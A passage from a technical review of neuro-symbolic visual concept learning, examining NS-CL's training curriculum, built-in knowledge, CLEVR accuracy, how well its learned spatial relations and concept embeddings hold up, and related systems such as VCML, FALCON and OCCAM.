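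### Easy questions first

At the start of training, the vision networks need correct programs to learn from, but the parser needs reasonably accurate vision to learn which programs are correct. Yi and colleagues avoided this problem by using labelled scenes and 270 annotated programs. Mao and colleagues instead used a curriculum, starting the training with simple questions about nearly empty scenes.

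In the training curriculum, a question's difficulty is the depth of its program. "What is the shape of the red object?" corresponds to `Query(shape, Filter(red, Scene))`, which has a depth of 3, and the deepest programs in CLEVR have a depth of 9. The first lesson has only questions of depth 3, which ask for an attribute, for a count, whether something exists, or whether two objects match. The second lesson adds relations, with programs of depth less than 5, and keeps the operators and embeddings for attributes such as colour and shape frozen. The last lesson covers all of CLEVR's questions. Vision is fixed for the first few iterations of this lesson, and then everything trains together. Over the whole curriculum, the scenes grow from three objects to ten.

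The early lessons help because they offer few ways to make a mistake. In a scene with three objects, a random guess at which one is red is right a third of the time, and a short question with one attribute and one object concept allows only a few sensible programs.

Mao and colleagues called the curriculum essential. When they trained on scenes of all sizes from the start, the vision module's accuracy stayed close to chance, even on the simplest questions. When they trained on questions of all depths from the start, joint training of the vision module and parser didn't converge.

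The experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that "very slow" may be a better description than "impossible". They trained their version of NS-CL on the full CLEVR training set in three ways: with questions in random order, with a fixed curriculum like the one above, and with an adaptive curriculum of their own. Accuracy on the validation set, in per cent, developed like this:

| Order of questions | 70,000 iterations | 280,000 | 420,000 | 700,000 |
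|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.3 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 44.7 |
| Fixed curriculum | 44.1 | 44.0 | 57.2 | 95.9 |
| Adaptive curriculum | 53.9 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 99.3 |

When Li and colleagues trained the system on examples in random order, it converged after about 1.2 million iterations, compared with 800,000 with the fixed curriculum and 400,000 with the adaptive one. For the first 700,000 iterations, its accuracy was slightly below the 47.0% that Johnson and colleagues had reported for a network that never saw the images, so learning would have appeared to fail if training had stopped then.

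Li and colleagues' adaptive curriculum uses item response theory, a method for scoring school tests. It estimates the difficulty of each concept and the system's current competence at it. The sigmoid of competence minus difficulty gives the chance that the system recognises the concept. Multiplying these chances gives the chance of answering a question correctly, so a question with two concepts at 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.45. The curriculum leaves out questions that are currently too easy or too hard, and accuracy depends heavily on how strictly it does this. In one run that excluded too many of the hard questions, accuracy stopped at 70%.

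### What the programmers supplied

NS-CL trains without attribute labels or annotated programs, and Mao and colleagues wrote that it "needs no extra labels", in contrast to the 2018 system. But a good deal of knowledge about CLEVR is built in before training on questions begins.

| Part of the system | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The 13 operations and their formulas | Programmers wrote them |
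| The list of concept words, and the type of each | Programmers wrote it |
| The attributes (colour, shape, material, size) | Programmers chose them and gave each an operator |
| The boxes around objects | A detector trained on 4,000 extra images with marked boxes |
| Basic visual features | A network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and then adjusted through answers |
| The order of the lessons | Programmers set it, using the depth of each question's program |
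| Attribute operators and concept embeddings | Training on answers |
| The translation of questions into programs | Training on answers |

The operations are the largest part of what is built into NS-CL, so it never has to learn what it means to count or to compare two numbers. It also doesn't have to learn to pick out objects, since the detector finds them before concept learning begins.

Each concept in NS-CL's word list corresponds to a single word, and the rules specify in advance that "red" describes an object, "left" relates two objects, and "color" is an attribute. A child who hears "left" for the first time has to learn what kind of word it is, but NS-CL only has to learn which pairs of objects it applies to. Mao and colleagues left the automatic discovery of concept words to future work, and suggested that a part-of-speech tagger could find them in ordinary language.

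The ImageNet features mattered little. Replacing the pretrained network with a randomly initialised one lowered accuracy on CLEVR's questions from 98.9% to 98.2%, according to the appendix (the main text gives the loss as half a point). Shape was the only attribute on which performance dropped noticeably. Mao and colleagues guess that a network trained on photographs has already learned something about shapes.

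The curriculum also contains knowledge, because sorting questions by the depth of their programs requires knowing the programs, which CLEVR provides. NS-CL never trains on these programs directly, but they determine when each question enters training. Li and colleagues objected that such a hand-made curriculum relies heavily on people's assumptions about what is difficult, and their adaptive version was meant to remove those assumptions. It estimates difficulty from the system's right and wrong answers, but it still requires knowing which concepts occur in a question.

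Learning these concepts is still not trivial, because no one gives NS-CL a red object labelled "red", and the embedding for "red" starts with no connection to the colour. But the task is quite narrow. NS-CL has to learn about twenty concepts (15 for objects and four for spatial relations in CLEVR), and programmers have already decided what kind of thing most of them should represent.

### Accuracy with much data and with little

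In 2019 Mao and colleagues reported that NS-CL, trained on 5,000 of CLEVR's 70,000 training images, answered 98.9% of the validation questions correctly. MAC, the best of the earlier networks that also did without annotated programs, had reached the same accuracy with all the images. NS-CL was a point better than MAC at counting (98.2% against 97.2%) and slightly worse on questions about whether something exists (98.8% against 99.5%). With the full training set, NS-CL reached 99.2%. The 2018 system, which used labelled objects, was still more accurate, at 99.8%.

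The clearest difference appeared when all systems had little data. Besides MAC, the comparison included TbD, a module network trained with correct programs. To find out whether the advantage came simply from having separate objects, Mao and colleagues also gave both rivals NS-CL's object features in place of the image, and in another variant used the outlines of the objects to direct the rivals' attention. Accuracy is again in per cent:

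| System | All training images | 10% of them |
|---|---|---|
| NS-CL | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| MAC | 98.9 | 67.3 |
| MAC with object features | 79.5 | 51.2 |
| MAC with object outlines | 98.7 | 68.4 |
| TbD | 99.1 | 54.2 |
| TbD with object features | 84.1 | 52.6 |
| TbD with object outlines | 99.0 | 55.0 |

Mao and colleagues attribute the gap to the fixed executor. MAC and TbD have to learn how to count and compare as well as what things look like, and 10% of the data is apparently not enough for both. The 2018 system supports this explanation, since it also has a fixed executor and needed only a tenth of the questions. A system can therefore learn from few examples without learning its concepts from answers.

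The variants with object features are weaker evidence than they seem. They did worse than the originals even with all the data, which suggests that the networks were poorly suited to the new input. TbD's layers, for example, became sensitive to the order of the listed objects, although that order is arbitrary. A network designed for lists of objects might have done much better.

Mao and colleagues also generated 20 questions per image for NS-CL's whole curriculum, about 100,000 in total, while CLEVR has about ten per image. Half of the 20 were simple questions from the first two lessons, including the new type for relations. In describing the comparison, they don't mention such extra questions for MAC or TbD, so part of the gap may come from better training questions. The reported lead also varies. In the 2019 figures, NS-CL was more than 31 points ahead of MAC, but in their 2025 article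 Mao and colleagues put its lead over all the systems compared at 14 points.

A fixed executor should also work on larger scenes and longer programs than those in training, because taking a minimum works the same way for ten objects as for three. To test this, Mao and colleagues trained on scenes with fewer than six objects and programs of depth less than 5, then tested on the full range of scenes and questions, except questions that required counting more than six objects. NS-CL's accuracy was 98.9% on scenes and questions like those in training and 98.8% on the full range, while TbD's fell from 98.8% to 91.9%. The result is good evidence that the visual concepts carry over to crowded scenes. It doesn't show whether the parser can generalise to longer questions, because both systems used question parsers trained on all of CLEVR.

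NS-CL's concepts also transferred to a different task, deciding whether a caption such as "There is a box right of a cylinder" fits an image. The researchers wrote a new, smaller set of operations and trained a new parser for it, but left the vision side unchanged. NS-CL was right 97.0% of the time, against 68.9% for a standard network that matches images with captions. That accuracy would have been difficult to reach if the embedding of "cylinder" had worked only in the programs used to train it.

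On the Minecraft scenes, learning from answers worked better than learning from labels, with NS-CL scoring 93.3% and the 2018 system 87.7%. Objects in these scenes often hide one another, so the detector places some boxes badly. The 2018 system could then learn from the wrong object's label, which couldn't happen to NS-CL because it didn't train on object labels.

On CLEVR, most of the remaining errors must come from vision, because the parser's programs are nearly perfect and the executor is fixed. When Mao and colleagues ran the programs on the true scene descriptions, more than 99.9% of the answers were correct, although this check also accepts a wrong program that happens to give the right answer. The one per cent of questions that the full model gets wrong are largely due to the detector drawing boxes badly or the model misclassifying whether a concept applies to an object.

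## Do the learned concepts pick out the right objects and spatial relations?

High accuracy on CLEVR's questions suggests that most of NS-CL's concepts are roughly right, but it doesn't show which ones. CLEVR's scene labels allow a more direct test. Mao and colleagues published the results of such a test for object properties, but only remarked on spatial relations.

### Object properties

To test the concepts directly, Mao and colleagues had NS-CL classify the objects in CLEVR's validation scenes and compared the results with the labels. Accuracy was about 99% for every property. Guessing would get colour right one time in eight, and size or material half the time. They report a more exact figure only for shape, which was 98.7%, or 97.5% when the vision network started without ImageNet features.

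This is the best evidence that the object concepts pick out the right objects. However, the validation scenes resemble the training scenes, so a concept that relied on the wrong property would also do well if that property always accompanied the right one. And even at 99% accuracy per property, about a third of ten-object scenes would contain at least one mistake if errors were independent, because ten objects have 40 properties between them.

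Mao and colleagues could not run this test on the rival systems. IEP (the module network that Johnson and Hariharan's group published in 2017), MAC and TbD work on feature maps of the whole image, so they have no entry for "object 3" that one could compare with a label. The only way to test their concepts was to ask them questions. Mao and colleagues therefore generated simple ones, such as "How many red objects are there?", for every concept in CLEVR. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

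| System | Mean | Colour | Material | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS-CL | 98.7 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 99.1 |
| IEP | 90.6 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 90.6 |

MAC and TbD came closer, with 94.4% and 95.4% on shape.

A correct count is weaker evidence than a correct label because it doesn't show which objects the system counted. If a scene contains one red cube and one purple sphere, a system that mixes up the two colours will still count one red object. Some counts are also easy to guess. With eight equally common colours, a scene of six objects has no red ones 45% of the time, so "0" would often be right if the colours in the questions were chosen at random.

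The test also mixes recognising with counting. Unlike NS-CL, IEP had to learn to count, so it could recognise every red object and still give the wrong number. One hint that this happened is that IEP answered 92.7% of CLEVR's own counting questions correctly, even though many of those are more complicated than "How many red objects are there?" Simple questions may be harder to count for because their answers are larger. About half the objects in a scene are large, but few are large red cubes. The eight-point gap between the systems is therefore a poor measure of how much better NS-CL's concepts are.

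Another experiment tested whether NS-CL could learn a new concept after its initial training. Mao and colleagues trained it on scenes without purple objects, then trained it further on 100 images that each contained at least one. On new scenes with purple objects, it answered 93.9% of the questions correctly, 4.6 points more than IEP and 6.1 more than TbD. They attribute this to the colour operator, which had already learned to separate colours from other properties, so the model only had to place "purple" in an existing space.

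That explanation is plausible, but many questions about a scene with a purple object have nothing to do with purple. If a quarter of them were about purple, and NS-CL answered the rest as accurately as it answers CLEVR questions in general (98.9%), its accuracy on the purple questions would be only about 79%. Classifying the purple objects directly would have shown how well it had learned the colour.

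### Spatial relations have no published score

Mao and colleagues wrote that the result for spatial relations was "relatively lower" than for object properties. They gave no figure in the main text or appendices, so a reader cannot tell whether "left" was correct for 97% of pairs of objects or for 80%. Their other evidence consists of example images, such as one in which the system found a yellow object left of a cylinder.

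They attribute this to CLEVR's lack of direct questions about relations, such as "Is the cube left of the sphere?" CLEVR uses relations to identify objects, as in "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" For this question, "behind" only has to separate the right cube from any other cubes. It can be wrong about every sphere, because the filter for cubes removes the spheres. Some CLEVR questions are close to direct questions about relations. If a scene has only one cube, the answer to "Is there a cube left of the sphere?" depends on a single pair of objects. But a filter follows the relation in this case too, and it can keep the correction from reaching "left".

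Mao and colleagues added counting questions to teach relations. These questions have no such filter, but even they don't specify which objects are on the left.

The caption test is the closest thing to a published score. Its captions all have the form "There is a big yellow cylinder in front of a gray object", so each contains one relation. NS-CL scored 97.0%, far ahead of the standard network, but that network was a weak baseline. Mao and colleagues also tested VQA systems on the captions where the second object is unambiguous. TbD scored 97.0% on these, NS-CL 96.9% and IEP 95.5%.

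NS-CL could hardly have reached 97% if its relations had been close to random, unless most of the false captions described objects that weren't in the scene. But the system can miss several correct pairs and still answer correctly. With three cylinders and two gray objects, there are six pairs, and the caption is true if any one of them fits.

More direct tests were possible at the time. In the same year, Kuhnle and Copestake (2019), in *What is needed for simple spatial language capabilities in VQA?*, evaluated various VQA models on data limited to spatial relations. Yuan, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *SORNet*, trained small networks to judge statements such as `left_of(red_mug, green_bowl)` from the vectors of the two objects, and scored them on each statement, using their simulator's record of which statements were true. NS-CL was meant to learn without such labels, but they could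 still be used in testing. Even so, *What's Left?* (2023), which presents a later concept learner, measures accuracy on CLEVR by whether the final answer is right.

### Comparing "left" with the scene file

CLEVR's labels contain everything needed to test NS-CL's relations directly. Johnson and colleagues published the true scene descriptions for all training and validation images. According to the dataset's README, copied on Hugging Face, each description gives every object's coordinates and a direction vector for each of "left", "right", "front" and "behind".

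Johnson and colleagues defined the other three relations in the same way as "behind". "Front" is the opposite direction, and "left" and "right" run across the camera's line of sight. With p for an object's position and d_left for the vector that points left, the definition is

object i is left of object j if (p_i − p_j) · d_left > 0

In an invented scene, a cube is at (2, 0), a cylinder at (0, 1) and a sphere at (−1, −2). The camera is at an angle, and d_left is (−0.8, 0.6). The dot product of each position with d_left is −1.6 for the cube, 0.6 for the cylinder and −0.4 for the sphere. A higher number means further left, so the order from left to right is cylinder, sphere, cube.

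The scene file stores the same facts as lists, one for each object, of everything to its left. The cube's list contains the cylinder and the sphere, the sphere's list contains the cylinder, and the cylinder's list is empty. NS-CL's grid for "left" has the same arrangement. Row j holds the probability, for each object i, that i is left of j. Once someone has matched the system's boxes to the true objects, the two can go side by side. In each cell below, the first number is the true value and the second an invented probability from the learned grid:

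| Left of the... | Cube | Cylinder | Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | – | 1 / 0.96 | 1 / 0.40 |
| Cylinder | 0 / 0.03 | – | 0 / 0.08 |
| Sphere | 0 / 0.15 | 1 / 0.91 | – |

If a probability above 0.5 counts as a yes, five of the six judgements (83%) are right. Random guessing would get 50%, because half the true values are 1. The mistake is in the first row, where the system fails to place the sphere left of the cube.

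Many questions would never reveal this mistake. The model answers "What color is the cylinder left of the cube?" correctly because it uses the 0.96. For "How many objects are left of the cube?", it adds 0.96 and 0.40 to get 1.36, which is closer to 1 than to the correct answer, 2. Comparing the grid with the scene file reveals the error whatever the questions. This check would also work for other systems that compute this kind of grid, including the CLEVR model in *Jointly Learning Truth-Conditional Denotations and Groundings using Parallel Attention* (2021).

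### Checks that need no labels

Some errors are visible in the learned grid alone. Of any two objects, one should be left of the other, so the two probabilities for a pair should add to about 1. They do for the cylinder and the cube (0.96 + 0.03) and for the cylinder and the sphere (0.91 + 0.08), but for the sphere and the cube the sum is only 0.55. At least one of that pair's probabilities is therefore wrong, but the sum doesn't show which.

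The same check would expose a "left of" concept that actually meant "in the left half of the image". Such a concept could produce correct answers to a fair number of questions, but if two objects were both in the left half, it would classify each as left of the other.

A second check compares the grids for "left" and "right". If the sphere is left of the cube, then the cube is right of the sphere, so one grid should be the other with its rows and columns exchanged. Nothing in NS-CL enforces this, because "left" and "right" have separate embeddings. (Whether the embeddings themselves reflect that the two words are opposites is a different question.)

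"Left of" is also transitive. If the cylinder is left of the sphere and the sphere is left of the cube, the cylinder must be left of the cube. A grid can pass the pair check and still put the cube left of the cylinder, which is impossible in a real arrangement. This check is easy to pass with three objects, since deciding each pair by coin toss would give a possible order three times out of four, but with ten objects it would do so only about once in ten million attempts.

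The formula for "same colour" always makes the relation symmetric, because the similarity of two colour vectors is the same in either order. Testing for symmetry therefore shows nothing about what the system has learned. Transitivity is still worth checking, because the formula doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the second colour vector is 50 degrees from both the first and the third, which are 100 degrees apart. With the constants from the earlier examples, the first and second objects have the same colour with a probability of 0.81, as do the second and third, but the probability for the first and third is close to zero.

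A relation can pass all these checks and still be wrong. The grids would be perfectly consistent even if the meanings of "left" and "right" were swapped, or if "left" ranked objects by distance from the camera.

In *CVT-Bench*, Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues (2026) applied a more thorough version of this idea to five multimodal language models, general-purpose systems that answer questions about images without a separate scene parser. They showed each model one view of a scene and asked where objects would be relative to each other from that viewpoint and from others. Half of their 200 scenes came from CLEVR's rendering software. They turned every relation in a model's answers into an inequality between coordinates, then calculated whether any layout could satisfy them all.

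On the CLEVR-style scenes, presented one at a time, 46.3% of the sets of answers were consistent, meaning that some layout could satisfy every answer in the set. This figure is an average over the models and three ways of describing the scene. Nearly all the consistent sets still contained an error: 43.0% of all sets were consistent but wrong on at least one of the dozens of questions about the scene. The models differed far more in consistency than in accuracy. Given the images, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.2% on a measure that penalises both missing and false relations, and 97% of its sets were consistent. Kimi K2.5 scored 71.0% on that measure, but only 8% of its sets were consistent.

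Separate scores for each relation can also reveal differences that an average would hide. *SpatialChain* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine vision and language, reports that Claude 4.6 scored 76% on "left of", 83% on "right of" and 93% on "in front of". It attributes the differences to shortcuts, since a model can often predict from the words alone what is in front of what, but not what is on the left. The perfect score on "behind" means little because the test had only three examples. Mao and colleagues' remark about relations in general may hide a similar pattern.

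These checks assume that "left" should mean what CLEVR's designers decided. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play Atari games using rules such as "move right if left of a ladder". The agents learned "left of" while playing, and the researchers then drew heat maps of where the concept applied. In *Kangaroo*, where a ladder is only useful to a player on the same platform, the learned "left of" covered horizontal bands along the platforms. In *Skiing*, it extended diagonally above the flags, because a skier moving downhill has to steer early.

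Shindo and colleagues report that training for reward alone often produced poor or uninterpretable relations, so they had a language model supply a rough general definition of each relation as a guide. Even a successfully learned relation can differ from CLEVR's "left". In *Kangaroo*, two objects on different platforms may be neither left nor right of each other, so the concept would fail the pair check even though it suits the game.

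## Do the embeddings capture how concepts relate to one another?

Someone who understands "red" and "green" also knows that both are colours, and someone who understands "ball" knows that it can mean "sphere". Such a relation between two concepts is called a metaconcept. NS-CL can classify nearly every object correctly without its concept embeddings capturing these relations, because CLEVR's questions are about objects, not words.

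### What correct answers leave open

NS-CL compares "red" with objects' colour vectors and "cube" with their shape vectors, which lie in separate spaces. The cosine between the embeddings of "red" and "cube" can be calculated, but it has no clear meaning. Rotating the whole shape space, including the objects' shape vectors and the embeddings of "cube", "sphere" and "cylinder", would preserve every similarity within that space and every answer, but it would change the cosine between "red" and "cube".

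The attribute weights, b, do record that red and green are both colours, but NS-CL may not have learned them from answers.

Within a single attribute, the cosine similarity between two concepts means something, but correct answers hardly constrain it. With the constants from the earlier examples, a similarity of 0.8 between an object and a concept gives a probability of 0.95, and a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.05. Suppose every object has a similarity of 0.8 with its own colour and only 0.2 with any other. The vectors could then lie in a fan, with the red objects at 0 degrees, the embedding of "red" at 37, "green" at 79, and the green objects at 116. The system would classify all the objects correctly, although "red" and "green" had a similarity of 0.75. Two words for the same shape, "cube" and "block", could meanwhile lie 37 degrees to either side of the cubes' vectors, with a similarity of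 only 0.28, so the two colours would look more alike than the two synonyms. Training needn't produce such an arrangement, but high accuracy doesn't rule it out.

Nothing in training particularly favors placing similar hues close together either. Answering CLEVR's questions requires telling cyan from blue, but placing "cyan" nearer to "blue" than to "red" doesn't help answer any of them. Cyan and blue objects may start out with similar features because they look alike, but the system is also most likely to confuse them, so training should push their features apart the most.

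The relation between a general concept and a specific one is even harder to capture. Because γ is the same for every concept, each concept covers a cone of directions of the same width, 60 degrees to each side if γ is 0.5. The cone for "tern" therefore cannot lie inside the cone for "bird" unless the two are identical. The objects could still be classified correctly, since they needn't fill the cones, but the two embeddings alone wouldn't show that every tern is a bird. The cosine also can't show which concept is more general, because it is the same in both directions.

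### Half-spaces instead of cones

Han, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Concept-Metaconcept Learning*, designed an embedding space that can hold such relations. Their system, VCML, uses the same kind of object detector and quasi-symbolic executor as NS-CL, but it places all objects and all concepts in one space. Each vector x stands for a half-space:

V(x) = { y : (y − x) · x > 0 }

To picture this, one draws the arrow x, puts a flat boundary through its tip at right angles to it, and takes everything beyond the boundary. The size of a half-space is the probability that a random point, drawn from a standard normal distribution around the origin, lands in it:

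Pr(a) = ½ [1 − erf(|x| / √2)]

Here erf is the error function, a standard function in statistics. An arrow of length 1 gives a probability of 0.159, and an arrow of length 2 gives 0.023, so longer arrows stand for narrower concepts. The entailment probability is the share of one half-space that also lies in another:

Pr(b | a) = Pr(a and b) / Pr(a)

Objects have half-spaces too, and the probability that object o is red is Pr(red | o).

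If "bird" has an arrow of length 1 and "tern" one of length 2 in the same direction, every point beyond the tern boundary is also beyond the bird boundary. Pr(bird | tern) is then 1, while Pr(tern | bird) is 0.023 / 0.159 = 0.14. Arrows at right angles make two concepts independent, which suits "red" and "cube" in CLEVR, where colours and shapes combine freely. Arrows in opposite directions give half-spaces that don't overlap at all. (Eight colours cannot all point away from one another. The best symmetrical arrangement gives every pair a cosine of −1/7, so the overlap between two colours is smaller than chance but not zero.)

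For each metaconcept, VCML has a small neural network that receives three numbers about a pair of concepts and decides whether the relation holds. Two of the numbers are the logits of the entailment probabilities, one for each direction. The third compares how often the concepts go together with how often they would by chance:

g(a, b) = ln [ Pr(a and b) / (Pr(a) Pr(b)) ]

In an ideal arrangement, the numbers would look like this:

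| Concepts a and b | Pr(a given b) | Pr(b given a) | g(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ball, sphere | near 1 | near 1 | high |
| bird, tern | 1 | 0.14 | 1.84 |
| red, green | near 0 | near 0 | far below 0 |
| red, cube | same as Pr(red) | same as Pr(cube) | 0 |

Han and colleagues trained VCML on two types of question. Visual questions such as "Is there any red cube?" come with an image. Metaconcept questions such as "Do red and green describe the same property of objects?" come without one, and the parser translates this example into `MetaVerify(red, green, same_kind)`. A wrong answer to either type changes the concept embeddings. The training therefore partly taught VCML the relations between concepts directly, and its results don't show what visual questions alone would have produced.

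### Relations between concepts it was never asked about

To test whether VCML had learned more than a list of facts, Han and colleagues left some concepts out of the training questions about each metaconcept. For example, training might include pictures of kids and children, and teach VCML that "airplane" is a synonym of "plane". VCML would first be asked whether "kid" is a synonym of "child" in the test, and would have to answer from what it had learned about the pictures.

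Han and colleagues used three sets of images. CLEVR has 22 concept words, including synonyms. GQA has questions about photographs, and they kept its 584 most frequent concepts. CUB has about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, and they added 166 families, genera and other groups to the species. The right answers came from CLEVR's own list of attributes, WordNet (a database of English words and their relations) and a bird taxonomy. The test covered the relations "synonym", "same kind", "hypernym" (a general term to a more specific one) and "meronym" (a part to a whole).

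The comparison included two networks that never saw an image. One, a GRU, read the questions using GloVe word vectors, which come from statistics about text. The other was built on BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, and the table gives the better of its two variants. Accuracy is in per cent, averaged over four runs, and always giving the same answer would score 50%:

| Images | Metaconcept | GRU, text only | BERT, text only | GRU-CNN (text and images) | NS-CL with added networks | VCML |
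|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | Synonym | 66.3 | 80.2 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CLEVR | Same kind | 64.7 | 80.1 | 61.5 | 92.3 | 99.3 |
| GQA | Synonym | 80.8 | 83.1 | 76.2 | 81.2 | 91.1 |
| GQA | Same kind | 56.3 | 68.2 | 57.3 | 66.8 | 69.1 |
| CUB | Hypernym | 74.3 | 75.6 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 94.8 |
| CUB | Meronym | 80.1 | 72.9 | 78.1 | 97.7 | 92.5 |

The NS-CL column describes a re-implementation by Han and colleagues, not the 2019 system as published. They added a two-layer network for each metaconcept and also trained the system on metaconcept questions. With these changes, cosine embeddings did as well as half-spaces on CLEVR's synonyms. The half-spaces had their clearest advantage, almost 15 points, on hypernyms, where one would expect cones of equal width to struggle.

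NS-CL, the older design, did five points better than VCML on meronyms. Han and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that the network added to NS-CL receives both embeddings whole, while VCML's receives only three numbers about them, which may omit information that helps match a bird with its parts.

VCML was almost perfect on CLEVR's "same kind" questions, which ask whether two concepts describe the same property. But in CLEVR, concepts that never apply to the same object always describe the same property, while concepts that describe different properties often occur together. The network can therefore answer correctly by checking whether the two concepts exclude each other. This shortcut fails with photographs, where "furry" and "bus" almost never apply to the same object but don't describe the same property. On GQA, VCML's accuracy on "same kind" questions was 69.1%, less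 than a point above BERT's. BERT's accuracy varied by about four points between runs, so this difference isn't good evidence that learning from images helped.

VCML's 91.1% on GQA's synonyms also calls for some caution. In another experiment on the same photographs, it answered 83.1% of its training questions correctly but only 52.3% of similar questions about new images, where guessing gives 50%. If the model in the synonym test had the same weakness, it could match synonyms while barely recognising what they refer to in new images. This could happen because two words that apply to the same training photographs can end up with similar vectors even if the system has only memorised those photographs.

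### Do the relations help with learning?

If a system has connected "block" with "cube", being told that they are synonyms should be enough for it to recognise a block. Han and colleagues tested this with three CLEVR words that appeared in metaconcept questions but not in the visual training questions. VCML answered 94.1% of the visual questions about these words correctly, compared with 80.2% for the extended NS-CL and 68.7% for MAC, the end-to-end network. On GQA, all the systems scored within one percentage point of 50%, as would be expected if VCML also couldn't recognise familiar concepts in new photographs.

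Metaconcept questions helped most when there was little other training data. When the task was to pick out the object matching a description such as "the red cube", they raised VCML's accuracy from 51.6% to 59.7% with 1,000 visual questions, but only from 73.8% to 74.9% with 10,000. On rare bird species, with five training images each, they added 1.7 points for VCML and about ten for MAC. MAC has no separate embedding for each concept, so a system doesn't need one to make use of facts about how concepts relate.

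*FALCON* (Mei, Mao and colleagues, 2022) learns a new concept from very few examples, supplemented by sentences such as "red is a kind of color". It represents each concept as a box in a high-dimensional space and each object as a tiny box, almost a point. The probability that an object is red is the share of its box that lies inside the box for "red". A species' box can lie inside the box for its genus. On CLEVR, accuracy was 68.5% with examples alone and 88.4% when the sentences were added. A single red cube doesn't show whether a new word refers to its colour, shape or material, whereas the sentence specifies that the word is a colour.

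Mei and colleagues also ran their models with other geometries, including cosine similarity and a plain dot product, which, unlike the cosine, depends on the lengths of the arrows. These are the results for one version of FALCON on bird species, in per cent, with a single example image for each new concept:

| Embedding space | Example only | Example and sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 76.4 | 81.3 |
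| Dot product | 64.6 | 74.1 |
| Cosine | 70.4 | 68.4 |

Sentences relating the new species to known groups made the model slightly worse when it used cosine similarity. Mei and colleagues tested four models, and in three of them the cosine version gained nothing from the sentences, while the box and dot-product versions gained about four points or more in all four. This fits the argument about cones, because changing an arrow's length changes how much a concept covers under the dot product but not under the cosine. But boxes also did best without any sentences, so their ability to represent hierarchies can't be their only advantage.

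Box embeddings don't guarantee a good hierarchy either. *Interactive Visual Task Learning for Robots* (2023) compares FALCON with a newer system, Hi-Viscont, in three domains, including birds and objects for building toy houses. They were about equally accurate on the most specific concepts, but Hi-Viscont was significantly better on more general ones, such as colours and what an object can be used for.

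### Finding the groups without being told

In all of these systems, people supplied the relations, at least for training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Visual Reasoning via Induced Symbolic Space*, tried to recover concepts and their groups from ordinary questions and answers. Their system, OCCAM, begins as a MAC-type neural network that weights objects differently as it processes a question. After training it, they looked at how much weight each noun or adjective puts on each object. For a word like "cube", the weights form two humps, one for objects the word fits and one for the rest, so a cutoff between the humps can be used to label each object as a cube or not.

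The result is a large table of ones and zeros, with a column for each word and a row for each object. Wang and colleagues then calculated a score for each pair of words:

θ(a, b) = P(a | b) + P(b | a)

"Cube" and "block" apply to the same objects, so their score is close to 2, and the method merges them into one concept. "Red" and "green" never apply to the same object, so they score 0, and the method puts them in the same group. "Red" and "cube" should score about 1/8 + 1/3 = 0.46, because an eighth of CLEVR's cubes are red and a third of its red objects are cubes. A statistical model with three clusters, starting at 0, 1 and 2, groups the scores.

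On CLEVR this recovered the designers' scheme exactly, including all synonyms and the four groups that people call colour, shape, size and material. It also grouped "left" with "right" and "front" with "behind". The method cannot represent that these pairs are opposites, since "left" and "right" exclude each other just as "red" and "green" do.

Wang and colleagues next removed the visual features and let the network reason only from the concepts it had assigned to each object and pair of objects. After they retrained the reasoning part, accuracy was 97.9% on CLEVR, down from 98.6%, and 54.2% on one of GQA's test sets, down from 55.6%. The induced concepts therefore contain nearly everything the network needs for these questions. This evidence is strong for CLEVR, because each object had exactly one value in each group. In GQA an object can be light or dark blue, so Wang and colleagues used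 numbers between 0 and 1, which can carry more information than the names of the concepts suggest.

GQA had no designers' scheme to compare with, so Wang and colleagues used human annotators. For each of 98 common words, the annotators picked two synonyms and two words they considered uncorrelated with it. Wang and colleagues counted a chosen word as a synonym if its probability in OCCAM's table, given the original word, was above 0.5. The table agreed with the annotators on 92.35% of the synonyms but only 63.78% of the uncorrelated words. GloVe's vectors, with a threshold tuned to give the best result, reached 76.02% and 60.71%. As with VCML, images helped a lot with identifying synonyms but very little with identifying which concepts are alternatives to each other.

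The method can fail to group words that people regard as alternatives, such as "black" and "white", because both can apply to the same thing, such as a zebra. The sky can likewise be gray and blue at once. The method can also group words that people wouldn't regard as alternatives. Wang and colleagues give "pointy" and "sandy" as an example of words that could form a group because they rarely apply to the same thing, although one describes a shape and the other a material or surface. "Yellow" and "orange" often apply together, so the method could merge them into a single concept, although most people would call them two similar colours.

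### Who decides which concepts are related?

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, tested concept vectors in a different family of systems. These are image classifiers, with no questions or programs. They first detect concepts such as "white tail" and then use them to predict a label such as the species of a bird. Raman and colleagues looked at each concept's nearest neighbours among the vectors and defined four measures:

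- Stability is the share of neighbours that stay the same when someone trains the model again from a different random start.
- Robustness is the share that stay the same after a small disturbance, for which they added noise to the images and flipped 1% of the concept labels.
- Responsiveness is the share that change when random values replace the images and labels.
- Faithfulness is the share that match the neighbours one gets by comparing how each concept affects the predicted label. (This is not faithfulness in the earlier sense.)

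They applied these measures to concept embedding models, which learn a vector for each concept while learning to classify; TCAV, which extracts a direction for each concept from a trained network; and Concept2Vec, which learns vectors from how often concepts occur together. Their standard of comparison was the "label basis", which represents each concept by a list with a 1 for every training image labeled as having the concept and a 0 for every other image.

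The results on bird photographs, with 112 concepts and three neighbours for each, were:

| Vectors | Stability | Robustness | Responsiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Concept2Vec | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Label basis | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

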